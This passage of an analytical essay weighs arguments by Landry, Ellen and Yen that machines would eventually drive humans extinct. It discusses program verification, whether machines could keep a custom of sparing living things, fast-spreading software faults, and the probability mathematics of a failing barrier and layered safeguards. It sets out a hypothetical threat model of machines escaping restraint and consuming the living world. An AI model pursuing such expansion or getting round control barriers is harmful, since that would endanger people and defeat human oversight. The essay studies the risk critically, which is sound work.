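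Landry also cites a mathematical result, apparently Rice's theorem, that no program can determine for every possible program whether it has a given property. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have proved that at least one small operating-system core meets its specification. Landry answers that a learning machine counts as the general case because nobody can predict what it will learn. A machine could accept only software changes it could check, but this would limit its learning, and checking the software wouldn't establish what the hardware will do to the air or water.

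### Could machines have sacred cows?

Some of Ellen's critics think that values could hold back expansion even if it were profitable. One asked him why there are still cows in India, where the Hindu majority could eat them but regards them as sacred. An AI civilisation might similarly keep a custom of leaving the living world alone. Another participant pointed out that the Indian custom has an economic side, since a family with too little land for a cow can let one graze on other people's land.

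Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a short time in evolution. He added that cows and people need similar surroundings and that people benefit from the milk. Machines would share neither interest with living things. People who eat meat stop growing at adult size, whereas machines could keep consuming the living world to build more machines. He concluded that almost every machine would have to show restraint, and that selection would not favor it.

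The appeal to evolutionary time doesn't help his case much. Landry expects machines to cause extinction in under 500 years, and Hinduism has lasted eight times as long by Ellen's figure. However, machine generations might be much shorter than human ones.

His point about growth is stronger. Someone who illegally slaughters a cow doesn't produce more people who slaughter cows, but a factory that broke the machines' custom could build other factories that broke it too. Still, not every factory has to show restraint if others can stop the offenders in time. A factory that doubled every year would take about 20 years to become a million factories, which gives people and other machines time to shut it down. Software can spread much faster. In 2003 a computer worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. A fault that spread as quickly through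 the software upholding the custom could remove the custom from many factories before anyone reacted.

### Must a gap in the barrier eventually come?

Yen's argument requires the barrier between machines and life to hold perfectly for ever. Ellen similarly writes that the chance of human extinction converges towards certainty over the long term. Whether a gap must come depends on how the risk changes from year to year. If p<sub>1</sub> is the risk in the first year, p<sub>2</sub> the risk in the second year if the barrier has held until then, and so on, then

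chance of no gap = (1 − p<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>) × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>) × …

| Yearly risk of a gap | No gap in 100 years | No gap in 1,000 years | No gap ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.001% every year | 99.9% | 99% | 0% |
| 1% at first, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% … | 95% | 93% | 0% |
| 1% at first, then half as much each year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the yearly risk of a gap in the barrier stays constant, a gap is certain to appear eventually, however small the risk. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, it never reaches zero, but the yearly risks add up to only 2%, so the barrier has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever. In general, the barrier has some chance of lasting for ever if and only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total and none of them is 100%.

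Proving that a gap must come eventually would not establish when. With the risks in the third row, a gap is certain in the end, but the barrier has about an 80% chance of lasting five billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining lifetime. Ellen recognises the difference in a note to *The Control Problem*, saying that "long term" means infinite time in theory but decades to centuries in practice.

The critic who raised the sacred cows suggested many layers of safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ten independent safeguards, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, would have a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of all failing in the same year. But real safeguards often share weaknesses. A software fault that could disable all ten, and had a one in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, would account for almost all of the risk. Ellen argues that backups work well in aircraft because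 the software isn't constantly changing, whereas learning machines would keep changing in ways their safeguards weren't designed to handle. This is a good reason to doubt that the risk would fall steadily, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

A gap doesn't have to lead to extinction either. Landry cites a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024, despite procedures meant to prevent it. Nobody died, and American regulators grounded similar aircraft for inspection the next day. If the barrier had a 1% chance of a gap each year, but people or machines closed 99 gaps in 100 before anything dangerous got through, the chance of a safe century would be 99% instead of 37%. Yen assumes that a single gap would be fatal, so he would have to show that nobody could stop the first machine to get through while it still had only a few copies.

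To support Landry's figure of 500 years, his defenders would need to estimate the yearly risk of an irreversible failure, after allowing for repairs, and show that it stays high enough for long enough. A constant risk of about 0.14% a year would give a 50% chance of extinction within 500 years, and 0.9% would give a 99% chance. Experience alone could not rule out such risks quickly, because even after a barrier had held for a century, we could be 95% confident only that a constant yearly risk was below about 3%.
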